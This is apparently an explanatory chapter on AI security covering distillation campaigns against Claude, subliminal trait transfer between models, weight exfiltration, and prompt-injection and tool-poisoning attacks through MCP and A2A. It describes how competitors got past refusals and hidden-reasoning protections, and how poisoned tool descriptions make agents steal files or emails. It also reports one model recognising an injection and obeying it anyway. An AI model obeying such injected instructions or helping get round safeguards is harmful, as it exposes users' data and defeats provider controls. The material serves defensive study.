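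Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the February campaigns from IP addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

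Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names StepFun and five of the companies in the table, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

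The advisory has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1.

Some of the campaigns also exposed data from the accused companies' customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. The forwarded requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from large Chinese companies. TLS doesn't prevent this kind of exposure, because it can't stop a recipient from passing data on.

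### What the accused side replied

The public replies have come mainly from China's government. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times by 25 June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

After the US advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, arguing that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Chen and Li (2026) report the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* and add that the advisory offered no evidence. The ministry had made a similar statement in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s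 Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries.

Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, with dates, numbers of accounts and descriptions of the methods. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has argued for limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its figures. The evidence that someone collected Claude's answers on a very large scale seems strong, but it doesn't establish how much those answers improved any particular model.

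### How much does the student gain?

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also says distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to it. The US agencies say distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they give no measurements either.

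If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained roughly 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 151 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many. The exchanges would be too little text for the first, longest stage of training, but a very large amount for the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and use tools.

Measuring the gain from distillation would require training two otherwise identical student models, one with the teacher's answers and one without. No such test seems to be public for the models in dispute. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers found evidence of distillation lacking in that case, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations, which do not rule out distillation.

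### Rate limits, account checks and hidden reasoning

Limiting the number of requests per account forces a competitor to use more accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 100 per account per day, the same traffic would need about 30,000 accounts, which is expensive but not far beyond the largest network Anthropic described. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to block this traffic would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

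Account checks have a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to an organisation and ban them together, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. This should make new accounts more expensive, but it doesn't help when a reseller uses a customer's stolen access key or a company buys saved conversations without ever contacting Anthropic.

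Hiding the reasoning makes each exchange less useful for training. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference that lets the service retrieve the full version later in the conversation. Competitors have found several ways around this. Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude include its reasoning in the visible answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude refused most of them, and the company then scaled up the few techniques that worked.

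Anthropic responded by preventing new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. Such edits are a common step in these attacks. Hiding the full reasoning traces plausibly helps too, but Anthropic hasn't published how much less a student model learns from summaries than from full traces.

Stronger safeguards can also push a competitor towards another model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is one reason Anthropic and the US agencies want AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts.

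The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the student model learns less. This could work even when a ban would only prompt the competitor to open new accounts. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Passing on a trait through numbers

A student model can also acquire a trait that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model with a strong preference for an animal could pass on that preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

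Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it continue number sequences 30,000 times. They discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction, then asked both students about their favourite animal. They ran the same experiment with actors and politicians.

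The strongest reported result involved Donald Trump. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Both were trained only on numbers in this step. But the results varied widely. Qwen became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. When the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, traits still passed to the student, though usually more weakly.

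A filter for words about animals can't stop this, since the lists contain none. Restricting the format didn't help either, because the preference transferred more strongly through single-digit numbers than through three-digit ones. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing one teacher's lists from the control lists, where 0.5 is chance.

Ordinary text can also pass traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal only paraphrased unrelated text, and filters removed paraphrases that hinted at the preference. Two of five preferences still passed strongly to the student model. The researchers could not rule out that small differences in meaning had survived the filters.

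### Does the student need the same starting model?

The original explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose both start from $\theta_0$, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change $\Delta$ to its weights. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the table $J$ describes how those outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

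$$\Delta^{T}\left(\eta J^{T}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly towards it, even though the training data are only numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ differs from the teacher's and the result no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They trained thousands of small students under many settings. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median increase in that probability among those students. The first four rows are for versions of Pythia-160M.

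| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some effects were much larger than the medians. The largest increase between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61.1 points, so an attacker who could try many settings might find one that works.

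*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the weaker transfer. An instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal vectors in one direction, and the student learns that direction from the numbers. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so learning it has less effect on a different model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest with LoRA adapters of medium width and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. A Qwen student of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights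 of Pythia-160M, but their model was over 40 times smaller, so both results may be right. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked on only one of four models.

Asking a student model only for its favourites can miss some of what it picked up from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained on numbers also represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated owls, though its student never named the owl as its favourite.

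For the distillation campaigns, this evidence suggests that Claude's incidental preferences would pass only weakly to a competitor's model, which has different starting weights. The risk is greater when a company distils one version of its own model into another, or when people fine-tune a popular open model on published data generated by that same model. An attacker could try to pass on a harmful trait this way without planting the visible examples used in an ordinary backdoor. Users of such data can reduce the risk by choosing a student model with different starting weights from the teacher's, and by testing the student's behaviour as well as filtering the data.

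### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the original model, with all its abilities, and can run it without the owner's limits or monitoring. The thief has to move far more data than someone who steals a password, and this gives the owner a chance to notice. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per weight. At 10 MB per second, copying it takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{7}\text{ bytes per second}}=100{,}000\text{ seconds}\approx 28\text{ hours}$$

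If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, the same theft takes over 11 days. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each share would be 100 MB, which takes ten seconds to send at 10 MB per second. The attacker can also compress the weights first, and storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would halve the time.

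A very slow leak may be worthless to the thief, because the model could be out of date before the copy is complete. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the owner's security staff time to find and stop it.

Strict limits on outgoing data suit machines that store or train models, because these have little reason to send much out. They are harder to apply to machines that answer customers, because a busy service may send out as much as 1 TB a day in normal use. An attacker who controls such a machine could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, so researchers are also developing ways to check a model's outputs for leaked weights. Limits on total traffic also do little against distillation, which uses the answers the company intends to send.

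A 2024 framework from the research organisation RAND defines five security levels for model weights. Rinberg and colleagues summarise each level by the attackers it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate effort or not targeting the company in particular |
| SL3 | organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
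| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | most of those hackers' top-priority operations |

Not all AI companies describe their security on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its protections, which included early limits on outgoing traffic, should stop most attackers, such as criminal groups. The claim didn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, so it falls somewhat short of SL3, which includes protection against insiders. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, because publishing the defences in full would also help attackers.

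## Connecting an agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol

People who use agents often install software written by strangers, because connecting a tool that someone else wrote is the quickest way to give an agent a new ability. The most common standard for connecting these tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and which underwent a large revision in July 2026. The announcement of the revision reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building MCP programs (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

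### One session, message by message

An MCP client is the part of an agent's software that handles tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's computer or on the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the messages that the client and server exchange. For example, if a user asks an agent to email a summary of a contract to a colleague, Dana, the agent could use a server that offers a tool for sending email.

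1. The client connects, either by starting a local server as a program or by contacting a remote one. It can send `server/discover` to learn what the server supports. This step is optional, because the July revision abolished the opening handshake and every request now includes the protocol version.
2. The client sends `tools/list` to ask which tools the server offers.
3. The server replies with a list. The entry for the email tool might look like this:

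```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

4. The agent's software copies the list into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The model then writes a request to use `send_email`.
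5. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name, Dana's address, a subject line and the summary.
6. The server sends the email and returns a short result, such as "Email sent". The software adds this to the context, and the model tells the user that the job is done.

The model receives only the tool's name, description, list of inputs and results, not the server's program code.

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, describe how the model $M$ chooses its next action $a_t$:

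$$a_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid h,\, p,\, S_t,\, R_{\le t})$$

Here $h$ is the agent's standing instructions, $p$ is the user's task, $S_t$ is the tool descriptions and $R_{\le t}$ is all the results so far. Whoever runs the server writes $S_t$ and $R_{\le t}$. Prompt injection works through tools because all four reach the model as one sequence of tokens, where an instruction hidden in a description can look just like one from the user. Training can teach a model to give the user's words more weight, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will.

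### How attackers use tools

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. The description of a calculator might add that the model must first read the user's password file and include its contents in a "note". The user asks for a sum and gets the right answer. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a tool that offered a fact of the day could steal a user's entire WhatsApp history. The agent doesn't have to call the poisoned tool for the attack to work, because the tool's description is already in the agent's context.

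Tool results can contain instructions too, even if the server is trustworthy. A tool that fetches the user's email will also fetch a message that a stranger wrote to manipulate the agent.

An attacker can also wait until the user has approved a tool and then change it. The server may return a new description the next time the client requests the list of tools, or the tool may start behaving differently while its description stays the same. Servers are supposed to notify the client when the list changes, but a malicious server can omit the notification.

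Other attackers impersonate a trustworthy server. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two servers advertised as a way for agents to check a user's points at two cryptocurrency exchanges. As soon as an agent started either server, the server installed one program that steals data and another that alters the clipboard to divert payments. The 23 wallets linked to the clipboard program have received about $49,900 since February. The attack used no prompt injection, and the harm began before the model had called any tool. Server directories offer little protection against such fakes. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers.

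Finally, one server can influence how the agent uses another. An agent connected to several servers reads all their tool descriptions together, so an attacker's description can make claims about another server's tool. In a small test reported in *MCPXKIT* (2025), with ten runs per case, agents switched to the attacker's tool more than 80% of the time when its description called the original outdated, and more than 70% of the time when it only claimed to be the best tool.

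Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, such as `send_email`. The specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix, but doesn't require it. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider, so an agent may run the wrong server's tool.

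### The postmark-mcp theft

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was an email tool called postmark-mcp. A developer uploaded it to npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, on 15 September 2025. SC Media, a security news site, reports that it copied a genuine project by the company ActiveCampaign. Postmark, a service that sends emails for other companies' applications, said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

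The postmark-mcp package worked as advertised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an extra address in the BCC field of every email, so the developer, who owned the domain giftshop.club, received a hidden copy of everything the agent sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates this version to 17 September, two days after the first upload, so the 15 harmless versions were weak evidence of a good track record. The stolen emails could include invoices and password-reset links.

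It is unclear how many emails the developer received. Paubox, an email security company, reports a total of 1,643 downloads, but many of these may never have led to real use. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reported thousands of stolen emails, but this seems to be an estimate.

The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but this did not remove copies that people had already installed. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that users still had to remove the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked. Postmark's own service was unaffected.

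Koi complained that AI assistants send such copies without asking questions. This is a little unfair, because the model supplied a recipient, a subject and a text, and the server added the extra address afterwards.

### The number of tools that can change things

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Some only read data or help with analysis. Others, which Stein calls action tools, change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of all tool use over those 16 months.

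The two percentages are estimates based on downloads of 3,854 servers, and Stein couldn't observe whether agents called the tools. Acharya and Gupta mistakenly give the same figures as shares of all existing tools. Most action tools do work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The trend increases the harm that a hidden instruction can do, because an agent that can only read may give its user a false answer, while one with action tools can send away the user's files or money.

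Many servers are also open to anyone who finds them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any login. Some of these may provide only public information, such as weather forecasts, so the figure probably overstates the danger. More worryingly, the survey found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers it tested that use OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account.

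### Attack success on 2026 models

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected agents to two servers at once. The legitimate server had tools for handling files and sending web requests. The malicious server's tools contained hostile text, mostly in their descriptions. The researchers put a fake secret in the agent's folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and recorded whether it followed the attacker's instructions. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 setups, 11 of which used a framework (a software kit for building agents).

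The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs, but the rate depended heavily on the model. The table shows some of the results, from July 2026.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 of 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
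| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the prompt injection and carried out the instruction anyway.

The secret verifiably reached the attacker's web address in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. This count understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which in the test recorded the request but didn't forward anything. A real attacker may also succeed more often than the overall average by choosing the methods that work best. Instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance rule, succeeded 66% of the time, while instructions in invisible characters never worked.

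Birhan and colleagues' benchmark gives much higher figures. Across nine models and 25 types of attack, the average success rate was 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. The two studies aren't comparable, because this one covers not only poisoned tools but also attacks on the client software and the network connection, some of which the model can't observe. One of these redirects the client to a different server by changing the network address behind a domain name, and succeeded against every model.

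### Authorization in the 2026 specification

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a server can restrict who uses it. When a client calls a protected server without credentials, the server rejects the request and directs the client to a login service. The user logs in through a browser and approves a set of permissions. The login service then issues an access token, a temporary key unrelated to the tokens that a model reads. The client sends this key with every later request.

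Each key is valid for only one server. A server must reject keys issued for other servers and must not pass on the keys it receives. These rules stop strangers from calling a protected server and stop a malicious server from using a customer's key elsewhere. If the login service's reply includes a service name, the client must also check that name. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this check prevents a dishonest login service from obtaining a code that an honest one issued.

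Authorization doesn't stop tool poisoning, because the user has deliberately given the malicious server access. Authorization is also optional, and it covers only servers that communicate over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A local server instead takes its credentials from the settings of the computer it runs on.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how, in 2026, an attacker found a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, and read the session tokens of customers who had used the server. These tokens, which keep a user logged in, gave the attacker access to 56 customer projects. A stolen token works until it expires, so short lifetimes limit such damage, as does giving each token few permissions.

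The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. Akamai, a network and security company, says this ends MCP session hijacking but leaves developers to build important protections themselves. For example, a shop's server now gives the agent an identifier for its shopping basket and must check on every request that the caller owns that basket. If the developer forgets the check, anyone who learns the identifier may be able to use the basket.

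### Signed tools and narrow permissions

A publisher can sign its tool descriptions, much as it can sign a model, so that clients can reject an impostor. The ETDI proposal combines signed descriptions with OAuth to detect changes after approval. More simply, the client can store a hash of each description the user approves and ask for approval again if the hash changes. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 setups did this.

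None of these checks on descriptions would have caught the theft through postmark-mcp, because the attacker only had to change the program. Users who had asked npm for exactly version 1.0.15 would have stayed on a harmless version. Users of a remote server can't do this, because its owner can replace the program at any time. Secure hardware like that in Google's federated training could in principle prove which program a remote server is running, but someone would still have to examine that program.

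Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with a list of 23 attack methods. No single defence covered more than 34% of the attacks. They calculate that their own combination of defences would cover 91%, but this figure does not come from a test.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when a hidden instruction gets through. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, gives GitHub as an example. GitHub runs the MCP server for its automated workflows in read-only mode, sends any changes through a separate job with its own permission checks, and limits which tools an agent can see. A poisoned tool description can still include an instruction to delete a file, but such an agent has no direct way to carry it out.

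A tool that needs a dangerous ability for its normal work is harder to restrict. An email tool must be able to send email, and Wei and Xiong note that permission to send email doesn't specify which emails. They propose granting permission for particular effects, such as sending one summary to Dana and nobody else. An email provider that enforced that limit could have blocked the hidden copies. Wei and Xiong have worked out the rules for such a system but haven't measured one in use.

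### Filters and human approval

Another approach is to separate the user's instructions from text from servers, and to check the server text before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple filter that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool, for example to say which one to use instead.

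These false alarms show that descriptions are hard to separate from instructions. A good description has to tell the model when and how to use the tool, which is itself a kind of instruction. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that MCP should label text as either description or instruction. But a malicious server could use the wrong label, so the client would have to bar untrusted servers from giving instructions, and the model would still have to obey that rule.

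Birhan and colleagues used a second model as the filter. When it checked the user's task as well as tool descriptions and results, it cut the success rate across eight types of attack by about half (48.8%). The filter checked each description only once, when the agent first loaded the tool, so it would miss later changes. It also checked each result only after the tool had run, which is too late to stop the tool from deleting something.

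Human approval can stop a poisoned instruction if the resulting action looks wrong, such as sending a password file to an unknown address. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients show the user what they are about to send. Approval would not have stopped the postmark-mcp attack, because users would have seen the right recipient and text in every email, or the fake cryptocurrency servers, which caused harm before there was any call to approve. A user who has to approve hundreds of calls a day will probably also stop reading them.

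### Protocol, implementation or model?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The developers of MCP's software kit replied that the agent's software should review tool calls. LangChain, the most widely used framework in the study, replied that its library is meant to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft argued that the attacker must already control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset gave a similar answer about its Haystack framework but promised to clarify its documentation.

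Microsoft's argument is good for local servers. Someone who installs a malicious program has a serious problem whether or not it contains a prompt injection, as the fake cryptocurrency servers show. The argument is weaker for remote servers. They can't normally read files on the user's computer, but a poisoned tool description can get the agent to read those files for them. Trusting the server also doesn't help when a legitimate server fetches an email that contains malicious instructions.

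There is good evidence that the success of tool poisoning today depends more on the model than on the software around it. Nine of the 12 setups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, while the rates for models ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%. But the software can also make a difference. The rate was 16.6% for the framework Pydantic AI, largely because it does not allow two tools with the same name. It was 4.6% for AG2, because that framework's way of running tools rarely completed the calls that the attacker wanted. Neither behavior was meant to prevent tool poisoning, so deliberate checks could plausibly prevent more attacks.

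Newer models are still vulnerable to some attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related standard that lets websites offer tools to agents in a browser. Attacks that exploited how tools are registered succeeded at least 94% of the time on newer models, almost as often as on older ones. Attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions had average success rates between 0% and 59% on newer models, depending on the attack.

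Some faults clearly belong to particular implementations, whose owners can repair them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a well-known type of bug that lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another bug, in MCP's own Python software kit, which versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix. Poisoned descriptions have no such owner, because the software that passes them on is working as designed.

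Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision makes this worse by moving enforcement from the protocol to developers. Wei and Xiong want permissions, rather than model training, to be the main control. For tool poisoning, choosing a resistant model is the most effective measure tested at scale so far, although no provider guarantees that its next version will be as resistant. The case for permissions is stronger for attacks like postmark-mcp, where the theft happens inside the server and even a perfectly resistant model would have sent the email.

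## Delegating tasks to another agent through the Agent2Agent protocol

An agent that delegates a task through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) describes a goal and lets the other agent decide how to reach it, whereas an agent that calls a tool through MCP picks a function and fills in its inputs. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the delegating agent, or client, sees the other agent's public description and the state of the task, but not its tools, memory or plans. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but the client can't check what the other agent does with the data and authority it receives.

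Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026.

### A flight booked through three agents

Suppose Ana tells her personal assistant agent to book a flight from San Francisco to New York for at most $400. The assistant delegates the task to a travel company's booking agent, which passes the purchase on to an airline's agent. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange could go like this.

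1. The assistant downloads the booking agent's Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, network address and accepted ways of logging in. The assistant needs no permission from Ana for this if the card is public. The travel company wrote the card, so the skills on it are the company's own claims.
2. The assistant gets an access token from a login service and attaches it to every request. The booking agent can now tell which account is calling. This may be Ana's account, or one that the assistant's operator uses for all its customers.
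3. The assistant sends a message asking for the flight. The booking agent opens a task and returns a task ID, along with a context ID that groups related tasks into one conversation. Ana's $400 limit is only a phrase in the message.
4. If the date is missing, the booking agent sets the task to "input required", and the assistant answers under the same task ID. While the work continues, the assistant can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or give an address where the booking agent should send them.
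5. The booking agent now becomes a client. It reads the airline agent's card, logs in with its own token and opens a second task. The airline's agent sees a request from the travel company. It learns about Ana and her limit only if the booking agent mentions them, and it can't check whether they are true.
6. The airline's agent needs approval for the payment, so it sets its task to "authorization required". The booking agent does the same with its own task, and the assistant asks Ana.
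7. After the payment, the airline's agent returns the ticket as an artifact, A2A's word for the result of a task. The booking agent passes it on to the assistant, and could alter it on the way.

Even the IDs may not stay the same throughout the booking. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes agent networks in which each intermediary creates its own task and context IDs.

### How A2ABreak turned the specification into a map

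*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks that follow all of the protocol's rules. The attacker has a valid login and sends only permitted messages, and every participant has switched on all the optional protections. If an attack works under these conditions, the specification itself is flawed, and any agent that only follows the specification may be vulnerable.

The researchers turned the text into a state machine, which maps the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. For example, a task moves from "working" to "authorization required" when the agent lacks a permission.

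1. A language model read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules containing words such as "must" or "should". Merging the results and checking them against the original text left 929 statements.
2. Only 283 of these described states or the moves between them. The model built a separate map for each of six phases, from discovery to the end of the task. Joining the maps and removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions, down from 245 transitions.
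3. The model searched the map for paths on which a security goal fails although everyone obeys the rules. Another step tried to refute each finding, and three of the researchers then checked the remaining ones by hand.

Five searches produced 17 candidate flaws. The automatic check rejected only one, and the researchers rejected four more and removed a duplicate, which left 11. The paper reports an F1 score of 84.6%, but this only compares the automatic check with the researchers' verdicts on the same candidates, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the search missed. The map may also be missing transitions, since the method recovered only 210 of 297 known ones when the researchers tested it on 14 other protocols.

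The map seems to help. A language model that read only the specification proposed nine attacks, and all nine failed the same check, mostly because existing rules prevented them.

### The eleven weaknesses

| Phase | What the specification allows |
|---|---|
| Discovery | An agent can advertise skills it doesn't have |
| Discovery | The key for checking a card's signature can come from an address that the card itself supplies |
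| Starting a task | A client can enter another client's conversation by using its context ID |
| Doing the work | Updates can continue after a client has lost access |
| Doing the work | The pieces of a result lack adequate protection against tampering |
| Doing the work | Simultaneous requests can change something between a check and the action that depends on it |
| Doing the work | A client can direct updates to an address that nobody has verified |
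| Waiting for input or approval | An agent can end up with more authority than the task needs |
| Waiting for input or approval | The original user's identity gets lost along a chain of agents |
| Waiting for input or approval | Agents can wait for one another in a circle |
| Waiting for input or approval | A paused task can wait forever |

A malicious agent can easily exploit false skills. It can advertise cheap flights, receive Ana's passport number and return an invented ticket, all in messages that follow the protocol.

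The attack on conversations reuses a context ID. Suppose another customer of the travel company learns the ID of Ana's conversation. He logs in to his own account, opens a new task under her ID and asks the booking agent what budget they had agreed on. If the agent looks up conversations by ID alone, its answer can draw on Ana's messages, and his messages join the history it will use for her next request. The IDs in the specification's examples are long and random, so he would probably need a leak, such as a copied log file, to find hers.

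### What the maintainers answered

Lotfi and colleagues wrote formal models of three weaknesses (false skills, context IDs and lost identity) and used software to search them for violations, without attacking any running agents. The software found a violation in each model despite A2A's existing protections, and none after the researchers added their proposed fix. This is good evidence that A2A's rules permit the attacks, but it doesn't show how many real agents are vulnerable. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) similarly argues that analysing the specification doesn't show how an attacker would build a complete attack.

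A developer with the username amit-raut had already confirmed the context weakness in version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python software kit and reported it in March 2026. The proposed fix would have the kit record who first used a context ID and reject anyone else who tries to use it.

The maintainers did not adopt that rule. One replied that the protocol doesn't require a context to belong to a single user, and that each agent's developer decides who may use it. In April, another wrote that version 1.0 of the kit records who owns each task but never uses context IDs to store or fetch data. An agent that uses context IDs this way can see who is calling and make its own check. The same maintainer corrected some official sample code that handled this badly. In June, the Java kit gained per-user access control for tasks, according to WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026), but that announcement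 doesn't mention contexts.

The maintainers have a point, because a shared conversation can be legitimate, such as when Ana and a colleague plan a trip together. The A2A specification also requires access checks on every request and applies its limits to "tasks and other resources". This could include contexts, although Lotfi and colleagues read it as covering only tasks. But if the project's own developers got this wrong in their samples, other developers probably will too, so it would be safer for each context to belong to its creator unless the creator shares it, as Lotfi and colleagues propose.

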